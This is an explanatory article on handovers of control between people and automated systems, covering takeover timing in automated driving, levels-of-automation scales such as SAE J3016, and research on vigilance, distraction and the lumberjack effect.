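# Handover and mode switching between people and automated systems

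## What a handover is

A handover is a transfer of control, in either direction, between a person and a machine that share a task. Handovers happen wherever there is graded automation, which can run at several levels, each leaving a different share of the task to a person. An airline pilot can fly by hand, give the autopilot an altitude to hold, or let the flight computer follow a programmed route. Operators of a chemical plant may start it up by hand and leave normal running to automatic controllers. In a car, cruise control may manage the speed while the driver steers, or a more capable system may do both.

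As the machine does more of the work, the person's job becomes supervisory control, which Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the job into planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. A supervisor can often plan and program without time pressure, but may have only a few seconds to diagnose a problem and intervene, and may have been thinking about something else when it arose.

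### The timeline of a takeover

A takeover is a handover from machine to person. In one example, a car is travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway. Its system steers, sets the speed and monitors the traffic while the driver reads a message on the car's screen. Further on, roadworks close the lane and the painted markings stop. The roadworks are outside the system's operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for, so the driver has to resume control before the car gets there.

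*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems for speeds up to 130 km/h, gives road construction as an example of an "unplanned event". Such an event is very likely to happen at some point, but it is not known about when the system is switched on. A motorway exit is a planned event, because the route contains it from the start.

At 130 km/h the car covers about 36 metres every second. Suppose the system detects the roadworks from 360 metres away. It issues a takeover request, a signal for the person to resume control, in this case a chime and a flashing symbol. If the car keeps its speed, it will reach the roadworks in about ten seconds.

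Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, divide what the driver does next into stages. The driver perceives the signal, then looks up and works out where the lane ends and how fast the cars in the next lane are approaching from behind. The driver then decides whether to brake, change lane or do both, puts hands back on the wheel and feet back on the pedals, and makes the first steering or braking input. In practice the stages overlap, and a startled driver may grip the wheel before understanding what is happening. After the first input, the driver still has to slow down, merge and settle the car on a stable path, and control can be rough for a while after the system has switched off.

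Takeover time is the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate control input. If the system fails without issuing a request, the clock starts at the critical event, such as the appearance of a hazard. The international standard, ISO 21959, puts the end point at "the start of manual driving". *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) explains that researchers interpret this in two ways. Some stop the clock when the driver's hands return to the wheel or the driver presses a button to deactivate the system. Others wait for a meaningful input, typically a turn of the steering wheel by more than two degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. Liang and colleagues prefer the later point because hands can return to the wheel almost by reflex, while a deliberate input reflects a decision. The choice matters when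 comparing experiments, since the same driver in the same emergency gets a shorter takeover time under the earlier end point.

The time budget runs from the request, or the critical event, until the car reaches the system's limit or a collision. At constant speed it is simply distance divided by speed:

time budget = 360 m ÷ 36 m/s = 10 s

At 80 km/h the same 360 metres would give the driver about 16 seconds. A system that begins to brake as it issues the request therefore buys time for the driver. Liang and colleagues write the budget as a sum:

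time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

If the driver first turns the wheel after four seconds, the car has travelled 144 metres, leaving a buffer of six seconds, or 216 metres. The whole manoeuvre has to fit into that buffer. If slowing down and merging would take seven seconds, the car reaches the barriers before the driver has finished, even though the driver responded well within the budget. To set the budget in advance, a designer has to predict the takeover time and then decide how much buffer to add.

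Takeover quality is how safely and smoothly the driver controls the car after taking over, as distinct from how fast they respond. A driver who wrenches the wheel round one second after the chime has a short takeover time but poor takeover quality. Researchers have not agreed on a single measure of quality. They record sideways acceleration, steadiness of steering, lane position, and the minimum time to collision, which is the closest the car came, in seconds, to hitting something. These measures can conflict. For example, a driver may keep a safe minimum time to collision only by braking so abruptly that it alarms the people in the car.

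The terms used in this research can mislead readers because their meanings have changed. In *When terminology hinders research*, Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022) traced these changes through more than 300 papers. In the 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues that set the pattern for the field, "take-over time" meant the length of the advance warning, which would be ten seconds in the roadworks case. Most later work uses it to mean the driver's response time, which would be four. The meaning of "handover" has also shifted. Maggi and colleagues would reserve "handover" for what the party giving up control does and "takeover" for what the party receiving it does, so every transition would include both. It is simpler to use "handover" for the whole transfer and "takeover" for a person resuming control.

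### Who starts it and who ends up in control

The roadworks takeover is one of several kinds of handover, which make different demands on the driver. The most useful classification, from *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016), is based on what the driver and car are actually doing at a given moment. Official scales, such as the levels defined by the engineering body SAE International, instead set out what each should be doing.

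In Lu and colleagues' State 1 the driver does everything, and in State 2 the car handles either speed or steering. In States 3, 4 and 5 the car handles both, while the driver watches the road constantly in State 3, some of the time in State 4 and not at all in State 5. A driver who looks down at a phone can therefore change state without anything changing in the car. This is a monitoring transition. A control transition moves steering or speed control between the driver and the car. The driver reading a message, who glances at the road now and then, is in State 4 and has ten seconds to reach State 1, which takes both kinds of transition.

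Lu and colleagues then sort control transitions into six types by who starts them, who is in control afterwards, and whether they are optional or mandatory. All six could occur on the same motorway trip.

| Who starts it | Who is in control afterwards | Optional or mandatory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver | Optional | On a clear road, the driver feels like driving and switches the system off |
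| Driver | Driver | Mandatory | The driver sees the roadworks, notices that no request has come, and takes the wheel |
| Driver | Machine | Optional | The driver switches the system on after joining the motorway |
| Driver | Machine | Mandatory | The driver feels a heart attack coming on and gives control to the car |
| Machine | Driver | Mandatory | The system detects the roadworks and issues a takeover request |
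| Machine | Machine | Mandatory | The driver, now steering, fails to react to a braking lorry, and the car brakes by itself |

The car's level of automation falls when control passes to the driver and rises when it passes to the car. The transfer can be partial, as when a driver takes back the steering but leaves the car to control the speed. If the car only suggests a change and the driver makes it, the driver has started the transition.

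A transition is "mandatory" if a rule or an inability forces it. Machine-started transitions are always mandatory, because a machine follows decision rules that its programmers wrote and has no preferences. Mandatory transitions therefore vary widely in urgency. For example, some traffic-jam assistants on sale in 2016 switched off once the driver's hands had been off the wheel for a fixed interval of 10 to 30 seconds, depending on the manufacturer. This counts as a mandatory transfer to the driver even if the road is empty.

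A better guide to danger is whether the party that starts the transition also ends up in control. Drivers are usually ready when they choose to take the wheel, but may not be when the system hands control to them. Lu and colleagues conclude that the party giving up control must make sure that the other is able to drive and help it prepare. In the roadworks case, the car is giving up control, so that duty falls on its designers.

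Lu and colleagues classify only transitions that succeed, so their table omits safety-critical failures such as a takeover request that a sleeping driver never answers. When a request goes unanswered, the UN regulation requires the car to carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre on its own, aiming to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. The table also assumes that one party or the other has control. Under shared control, both act on the same task at once, for instance when the steering wheel gently pushes back against a driver who drifts out of lane. The balance between them can shift without any clear moment of transfer.

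Most handovers also change the system's mode, a state in which inputs and automatic behaviour follow a particular set of rules. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) defines modes more briefly as the different behaviours or functions of a system. Mode awareness is knowing which mode is active, what it is doing and what it will do next. A driver who brakes for the roadworks and wrongly believes that the car is still steering has lost mode awareness and is in mode confusion.

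### Bainbridge's ironies

In the roadworks case, the driver gets the wheel back at the hardest point of the trip, after a long stretch with nothing to do. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that the usual way of automating leads to this situation. She wrote mainly about process-plant control rooms, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate everything they can. The operator is left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, "an arbitrary collection of tasks" to which they may have given little thought. The operator has to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone who can. But automation takes away what a person needs for either task.

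One loss is practice. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new output level with a few smooth actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching may perform like a novice. When the output starts to swing, that operator cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction. And since people take over when something is already wrong, they need more skill than on an average day. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

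Operators also lose involvement in the process when a machine runs it. Someone running a plant by hand keeps a mental picture of it that includes predictions and decisions as well as current readings, and this picture takes time to build. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once must act on minimal information. Researchers describe such a person as "out of the loop", meaning that they have lost track of a process, or lost the skill to run it, because a machine has been running it. A motorway is simpler than a chemical plant, but the driver has only ten seconds to catch up.

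Monitoring also involves a contradiction, because designers install an automatic controller to do a job better than a person can and then ask a person to check its work. If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, take "irony" in Bainbridge's sense to mean a solution that increases a problem instead of reducing it. Bainbridge herself claimed only that automation may expand the problems with the human operator and does not necessarily remove them. She did not advise against automating. Where stopping is simple and cheap, she wrote, the process should shut itself down. Where it has to keep going, as with an aircraft in flight, thoroughly drilled responses can give the operator more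 time. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Cars fit this scheme awkwardly because a car, unlike an aircraft in flight, can stop, but it becomes a hazard if it stops in a motorway lane.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies, and it concerns professional operators whose employers can train them. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would seldom have to intervene. Private motorists rarely get such training. Those who use the system only on motorways keep some of their practice, because they still drive by hand everywhere else. Staying involved is harder than staying in practice, because a driver can lose track of the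 surrounding traffic within a single trip.

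## How level scales define the human's job

Engineers use level scales to divide automation into numbered steps, each with a different job for the person. One driving system may require the driver to watch the road the whole time, while another may only require them to respond to a chime.

### Ten levels for one decision

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), whose *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* reviewed ways of operating undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms remotely. Nobody could yet build a robot that could do this work alone, so they asked how a person and a computer might divide it. Their scale has ten levels, which later writers usually condense as follows.

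| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Makes every decision and carries it out |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Chooses from the full set |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses from the shortlist |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Chooses whether to follow it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person agrees | Approves or refuses |
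| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | May veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Can ask what happened |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person | May or may not find out |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the person | Has no part |

Suppose an underwater arm has to take a nut off a bolt. At Levels 2 to 4 the operator chooses the grip from a list that shortens with each level. At Level 5 the computer picks a grip and waits for approval. At Level 6 it picks one, counts down and closes the claw unless the operator objects. This countdown works like the time budget in a takeover. An operator who has looked away holds up the work at Level 5 but lets it go ahead at Level 6. From Level 7 upwards the operator can no longer prevent the action, only deal with its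 result.

The condensed list leaves out much of the original. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, point out that the 1978 table ran to three pages and had separate columns for the human's functions and the computer's, with arrows between them. These functions included requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and reporting on it. The table's title also limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", so a machine could work at several levels during one job. For example, the computer might search for a nut at Level 7 but need approval at Level 5 before gripping it.

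### Four stages of a task

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work of handling a situation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent, so a system gets four ratings instead of the single number the older scale gives.

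TCAS, the system that warns airline pilots of an impending mid-air collision, has different grades of automation at different stages. The first stage is highly automated, because TCAS automatically queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second. Analysis is also highly automated. The computer uses each aircraft's distance, closing speed and altitude to work out how soon it will pass and whether it is a threat. The grade for deciding is lower, because TCAS selects one manoeuvre, such as a climb, and announces it, which corresponds to Level 4 on the ten-level scale. Pilots have less freedom than that level suggests, because under aviation rules they must comply unless doing so would be dangerous. On most aircraft the last stage is manual, and a pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the climb. On some Airbus models the autopilot can fly it, which raises only the grade for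 acting but means the pilot has to watch the manoeuvre instead of flying it.

Researchers use "degree of automation" to mean how much of the work the machine does across all four stages. The degree rises when a machine does more within a stage or when it takes on a later stage, as the Airbus autopilot does.

Parasuraman and colleagues meant designers to use their model to decide which functions to automate and how far. The designer proposes a level of automation for each stage and considers how it would affect the operator's workload, awareness and skills. The designer then considers the system's reliability and the harm a wrong action could cause. By this reasoning, the case for automating the gathering and analysis of information is stronger than the case for automating risky decisions.

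The stages also let us describe a handover more precisely. When the driver at the roadworks takes the wheel, deciding and acting pass from the car to the driver. The car's sensors can still track the vehicles behind, and a display can show them to a driver who has only just looked up.

### The SAE levels for cars

Carmakers and regulators mostly use a different scale, from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016. The scale is based on a definition of the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of driving in traffic. This task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination or route.

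The fallback is a separate function. It is the response when the system fails or reaches the edge of its operational design domain. Someone or something must then keep driving or bring the car to a minimal risk condition. The levels differ mainly in who or what does each part.

| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
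| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Fallback-ready user |
| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Passenger |
| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | Passenger |

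Levels 4 and 5 look alike in the table because they differ only in where the system works. A Level 4 system has a limited operational design domain, such as one city centre or dry motorways, while a Level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could. No system had reached Level 5 by early 2026, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide to the scale from the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

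Only sustained automation counts toward a car's level. Automatic emergency braking acts for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged, so a car with no other automation is at Level 0. Ordinary cruise control is also at Level 0, because it holds a set speed without responding to traffic. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car in front, is at Level 1.

A level describes the feature in use, not the car. The same car might have Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 system for traffic jams and a Level 4 system that parks it with nobody inside. The driver's job can therefore change several times in one trip, and each change can cause mode confusion.

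SAE first published the scale in 2014, largely adopting the levels of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and adding Level 5. The April 2021 edition replaced one from June 2018 and was still current in March 2026. According to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the chief change was a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4.

### From supervising to standing by

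At Level 2 the driver supervises, which SAE International uses to mean monitoring the system, correcting it and doing whatever part of the driving it does not do. A Level 2 system can recognise only some of the objects and events on the road, so the driver has to catch the rest. The driver must also be able to take over all of the driving immediately and cannot count on a warning. A car that steers itself along a motorway is still at Level 2 if the driver has to watch the road, even with their hands off the wheel.

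The driver's duty to watch ends at Level 3. The person in the seat becomes a fallback-ready user, who must be able to drive and must respond to a takeover request (SAE's term is "request to intervene"). SAE calls the required state receptivity, and distinguishes it from monitoring by pointing out that people notice a telephone ringing without having monitored it. The driver reading a message on the way to the roadworks is therefore doing the job properly at Level 3, although the same behavior would be neglect at Level 2.

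A fallback-ready user also has to respond to obvious mechanical failures, even without a request to take over. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, the user should feel it and take over. But if the glass falls out of a door mirror, SAE does not expect the user to notice, since the system can drive without it.

The Level 3 system has to detect that it is about to leave its operational design domain or has failed, and issue the request early enough for the user to respond properly. It then keeps driving for "at least several seconds". If a radar sensor fails, for example, the car slows down while the user gets ready. SAE gives no exact figure, and its wording implies that several seconds are enough for someone who may have been absorbed in something else.

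At Level 4 the designers no longer count on anyone to respond. The person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may be asleep. A Level 4 motorway system may still sound a chime before the exit, since someone has to drive the rest of the way. SAE does not class this as a request to intervene, because safety does not depend on the passenger responding. If the passenger stays asleep, the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition.

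Some Level 3 cars can stop themselves safely in certain places, such as roads with a clear shoulder. They remain at Level 3 unless they can do so whenever necessary within their operational design domain. A Level 3 car may also have a backup that halts it in its lane when the user ignores a request to take over. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy and leaves it out of the definition of the level, but the UN regulation requires an automatic stop.

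The move to Level 4 also takes some authority away from the person. A Level 3 system has to give up control as soon as the user asks, because the user may have felt a fault that the sensors cannot detect. A Level 4 system may delay the handover. In a tight bend, it can hand over gradually as the passenger's steering shows that they are ready. In a convoy with gaps too small for a human driver, it can leave the convoy first.

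People still have a role at Level 4. When a driverless car meets roadworks that are missing from its map, a remote assistant may send it a new path, or look through its cameras and confirm that an object in the lane is an empty bag. The system still does all the driving. If its makers rely on a remote person to perform the fallback, even occasionally, SAE classifies the system as Level 3. AVSC (2026), an industry consortium run by an SAE affiliate, has issued guidance on the training, qualification and regular retraining of remote assistants, and on the design of their screens and controls.

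### Trains and ships

Metro operators grade automation from 0 to 4 under the international standard IEC 62290. At Grade 2 the system runs the train between stations, but a driver sits in the cab, watches the track and must be able to stop or drive the train at any moment. At Grade 3 the cab is empty. An attendant somewhere on the train handles the doors and emergencies but may need time to reach the controls, so designers cannot rely on that person to prevent a collision. Grade 4 requires no staff on board. The scale has no equivalent of SAE Level 3, in which the person at the controls need not watch the road but must respond within seconds. Railways can manage without such a level partly because a train, unlike a car on a motorway, is usually safe if it stops on its own protected track.

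In 2018 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, adopted four degrees of ship autonomy for a review of its own rules. At Degree 1 the crew run the ship with some automated processes, which may at times go unsupervised, and must be ready to take control. At Degree 2 people on shore or on another vessel operate the ship, with seafarers on board who can take over. Degree 3 is remote operation with nobody on board, so only the remote operator can step in. At Degree 4 the ship's own system makes the decisions, and the definition assigns no one to intervene. The degrees combine where people are with what the machine does. A Degree 3 ship could have less automation than a Degree 1 ship, because remote operators might steer it by hand all day. The definitions also don't specify how quickly the standby crew must be able to respond.

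### A level is a design claim

An SAE level records what the manufacturer intends. SAE International holds that no amount of testing can establish a system's level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on its knowledge of the design and tells users their role. SAE International defines a person's "role" as what the design expects of them, regardless of what they actually do. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is therefore still the driver, and a fallback-ready user who falls asleep keeps that role despite no longer being receptive.

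A Level 5 system remains Level 5 even if it comes to one road it cannot handle. Likewise, a prototype designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 during road tests, even though a test driver supervises it and steps in when necessary.

For this reason, a level is poor evidence of what was happening in a car at a particular moment. Lu and colleagues' states describe actual behaviour, so they can provide that evidence. Two cars may both be running Level 2 systems, one with a driver who watches constantly (State 3) and the other with a driver who has not looked up for a minute (State 5). In the second car, nobody is doing a part of the task that the designers left to a person. Designers can try to detect this by monitoring the driver, which SAE regards as useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3. SAE reports no significant misuse of Level 1 features, and at Levels 4 and 5 safety does not depend on the person's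 attention.

Manufacturers also have commercial reasons to prefer one level to another. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the dividing line is liability, which falls on the manufacturer from Level 3 upwards and on the driver below it. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from two models. Such systems cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. Both companies are instead promoting "Level 2+" systems, some of which steer hands-free and change lanes by themselves. SAE does not define such a level and rejects qualified or fractional levels because they blur who is responsible for what. A driver could easily take the plus sign to mean that less supervision is needed, but the duty to supervise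 is the same as with any other Level 2 system.

### The dispute over levels

Johnson and colleagues argue that level scales encourage designers to treat human and machine work as interchangeable, as if a machine could take over one piece of a job and leave the rest unchanged. In practice, the remaining work changes too. When the autopilot flies the climb, the TCAS pilot has to monitor it instead of flying it, which requires different information and skills.

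They also doubt that the ten levels form a true order. If the computer lists the options and the operator has no other way of knowing what is possible, the computer may influence the outcome more than the operator who chooses, even though choosing appears to involve more autonomy than listing. A machine's level also depends on the size of its task, and almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. Vehicles in the Urban Challenge, a US competition for robotic cars, drove a course with no human help and so counted as fully autonomous, though none could have bought groceries.

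The most important objection for handovers concerns coordination. In the 1978 table, a computer at Level 6 informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". The person must therefore follow what the computer is doing and have some way to stop it, yet the table contains no stop function. Johnson and colleagues propose that designers list what each party needs from the other at each step of a task. For example, to approve an action, an operator needs the computer's reasoning and some measure of its confidence, while the computer needs the approval and any limits on what it may do.

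A list of this kind for the roadworks would include more than SAE Level 3, which covers only the takeover request and the driver's duty to answer it. The driver needs to know why the car is handing over, where the lane ends and what is coming up behind. The car needs to detect whether the driver has looked up and has a firm hold of the wheel. Some useful exchanges are optional, such as a notice two minutes earlier that roadworks are likely.

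Some of this criticism applies more to how people have used the 1978 scale than to the scale itself. Sheridan and Verplank described a single decision and did not offer a method for designing whole systems. Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously others had taken the levels. The four-stage model addresses another part of the criticism by separating gathering information from acting on it. Johnson and colleagues reply that the model still leaves out how the stages depend on each other when a person does some and a machine does the rest.

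SAE International's scale is less open to criticism for leaving out how people and automated systems coordinate, because its purpose is narrower. SAE treats the levels as names for different divisions of work and denies that a higher number means a better or more advanced system. The scale's stated aims are to clarify the driver's role, help lawmakers define what a rule covers, give engineers a framework for specifications and save time in discussion. None of these aims requires the scale to describe coordination.

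It is more doubtful whether levels also help designers predict how people will perform. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* on this question opened with a critical paper by the engineer David Kaber. In a response, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with much of Kaber's criticism of the evidence. In their own research on complex process control, they found that such models did little to predict performance. Operators in those settings deal with many connected functions at once, so this finding may not fully apply to a driver controlling one car. Jamieson and Skraaning want researchers to study the problems that designers of real systems face instead of constrained, artificial tasks.

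Levels are most useful for assigning responsibility. A Level 2 design requires the person to watch the road, a Level 3 design requires them only to respond to requests to take over, and a Level 4 design requires neither. Regulators, buyers and designers need these requirements to be clear, and levels define them more simply than an analysis of mutual dependence would. But a system's level does not show whether the person can do the job it assigns. A manufacturer can correctly classify a system as Level 3 and still give its users too little time or information to take over safely.

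## What watching an automated system does to people

Watching an automated system for long enough can leave a person less able to do the job that the level of automation assigns them. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, describes three ways in which people who are out of the loop fail when the automation does. They may not notice that something is wrong, may not understand what is wrong, or may have lost the skill to fix it.

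A person supervising an automated system can miss a problem for two reasons. Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, falls during a long watch even if the person is trying hard. Attention also drifts to something else, such as a phone, when the system seems to be working well on its own. Wickens gives the example of a China Airlines jet that went into a barrel roll after its crew failed to monitor engine thrust.

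People understand a system less well when they watch it than when they operate it, because watching takes less active thought. They remember what they have chosen or worked out themselves better than what they have only seen, which psychologists call the generation effect. A pilot who picks and enters a new altitude will probably remember it, but may not remember a change made by the flight computer, even after watching it on the display. Keeping track of the automation is even harder if the display does not show what it is doing and why.

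Skill fades over a longer period, as Bainbridge described. Experiments that last an hour or two cannot measure this, and many of them recruit students who have little skill to lose. Most of the experimental evidence is therefore about noticing and understanding.

### Watching for rare hazards

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested how well people keep up the monitoring that SAE Level 2 requires. Participants watched the road for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to those they did detect. Detection fell by 30% between the beginning and end of the drive, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018). Although the car did all the driving, participants rated the work as demanding and stressful.

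This kind of decline has two rival explanations. On the underload account, people get so bored that they stop paying attention. On the overload account, constant watching uses up mental resources faster than they can recover. A designer who believes the underload account would give the driver more to do, while one who believes the overload account would give the driver less.

The same team ran a follow-up experiment to decide between them. Sixty drivers, with an average age of about 20, travelled along a straight, foggy road past cars waiting at junctions. About one car in 19 stuck out 38 centimetres into the drivers' lane, and the drivers had to press a button when they saw one. Each car was visible for only a third of a second. Some drivers passed a car every four seconds and others every two. The cars alternated between left and right for some drivers and appeared on an unpredictable side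 for others.

Drivers detected fewer hazards on the busier and less predictable drives. This favours overload over boredom as the cause, because those drives should have kept bored drivers more alert. Most of the decline in detection came between the first ten minutes and the second. In Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), Greenlee concludes that drivers must stay alert until automated systems can handle every situation, and that drivers are failing to do so.

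The follow-up was a harsh test because even its slower version presented a hazard nearly once a minute, far more often than on a real motorway, and showed each one only briefly. It also had no group that drove manually, so it cannot show how much of the decline came from supervising a machine and how much from the monotony of 40 minutes in fog.

In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) gave drivers visual tasks of various lengths and then showed them a road scene. How long drivers had looked away made no difference to how often or how quickly they detected an imminent hazard. Glaser and colleagues think that a hazard straight ahead captures attention automatically. This helps only once the driver is looking at the road, and it may not apply to a subtle hazard, such as a car that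 protrudes slightly into the lane.

### Where attention goes

Drivers in the vigilance experiments had nothing else to do, and those in the follow-up had to hand over their phones, whereas most drivers on the road keep theirs. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) pooled 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared Level 2 driving with manual driving. They expressed each difference in standardised units, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

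| Measure | Difference with Level 2 system on |
|---|---|
| Mental workload | No significant change (0.04) |
| Looking away from the road | More (0.51) |
| Side tasks, all studies | More (0.28) |
| Side tasks, simulators only | More (0.76) |
| Side tasks, real roads only | No significant change (0.11) |

Vasta and Biondi point out that supervision is a different set of tasks from driving and may be just as demanding, which may explain the workload result even though the car takes over the steering and the speed. When studies gave drivers a side task in both modes, drivers rated driving by hand as clearly harder (0.58). Without a side task, they rated the two about the same.

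Drivers may also keep their workload near a level they find comfortable. They might hang up before a tricky manoeuvre or pick up a phone at a red light. If they do regulate their workload this way, a driver whose car starts steering itself will look for something else to do, which would explain why the eyes move away from the road while the total workload hardly changes. *Effect of NDRTs on Driver Behaviour Patterns During Silent Automation Failures* (NDRTs are "non-driving-related tasks") lists relief from boredom as one possible motive for side tasks, alongside complacency and high trust in the system.

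The finding on glances is the firmest of the three. Vasta and Biondi found signs of publication bias, journals' tendency to print striking results and leave out null ones, in the data on workload and side tasks but not in the data on glances. The large effect on side tasks in simulators comes from only three groups of participants, who were in no danger of a real crash.

Averages may also hide changes that come with experience. In one of the pooled road studies, only drivers already used to a Level 2 system said that it reduced their workload. In another, which followed 19 drivers for up to a year, side tasks did not increase overall, but the drivers were more likely to browse on their phones when the system was on. Experiments on drivers new to the technology could therefore underestimate how much they will eventually look away.

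### The higher the tree

If supervision has these effects, they might grow as the machine does more of the work. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. More automation should improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this claim in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is the degree of automation). Their main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Onnasch led in 2014. Because the experiments covered tasks as different as process control and air traffic control, and few reported effect sizes, the analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and checked whether the results followed the same order.

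Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if a result rises with every step up in automation and −1 if it falls with every step. A value near zero means there is no consistent trend. Situation awareness, in the third row below, is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
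| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

All four averages go in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but the results of individual experiments often do not. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. Workload fell in six, did not change in four and rose in two. Only the benefit to routine performance was both strong and common across experiments.

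The analysts also looked for a point at which the harm from automation rises sharply. In the six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for choosing an action, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. They concluded that people cope much better with a failure if they have been making at least some of the decisions themselves. However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is based on very little data.

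Wickens describes an experiment that shows the same pattern. Participants moved a simulated NASA robotic arm past obstacles to a target. They steered it by hand, with or without a line showing the best path, or let an autopilot follow the line. They practised for several hours with automation that never failed, then completed six more trials in which it worked correctly. On the seventh trial the system had the wrong coordinates, so its path led into a table, and the hazard warning also failed.

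The autopilot gave the best speed and accuracy while the coordinates were right, but its users did worst when the coordinates were wrong. People who steered along the line themselves gained some of the benefit and lost little from the failure. Wickens stresses that the first failure is the worst, because nobody expects it.

### Does it hold for professionals?

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that such results come mainly from students doing simplified tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments involved anyone else, and these four show no clear trade-off. Airline pilots did better with more automation, as predicted. But air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure, and military personnel who planned routes for drones did worse with more automation even when the automation was working.

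Jamieson and Skraaning added a study with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. The operators carried out written procedures at four levels of automation, starting with fully manual. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts, while performance and workload did not change. In 2019 they concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

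Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that the study was not a proper test. Their most serious objection is that the failure was a stuck valve in the plant, while the automated procedure system kept working. An aid that works throughout might well help operators deal with a stuck valve, but this doesn't show how they would cope if the aid gave bad advice. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during a failure.

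They also questioned how the study measured awareness. Operators judged how important various plant readings were, and a well-trained operator might know this without looking at the current values. When the operators rated their own experience, they did report being more out of the loop with more automation. With eight crews in each condition, the study may also have been too small to detect a real fall in performance.

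These objections weaken the nuclear study as a refutation, but they don't fill the gap Jamieson and Skraaning identified. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still an open question whether the effect applies in real workplaces. Designers can also use the finding that a working aid can help professionals through a plant fault, whatever happens when the aid breaks.

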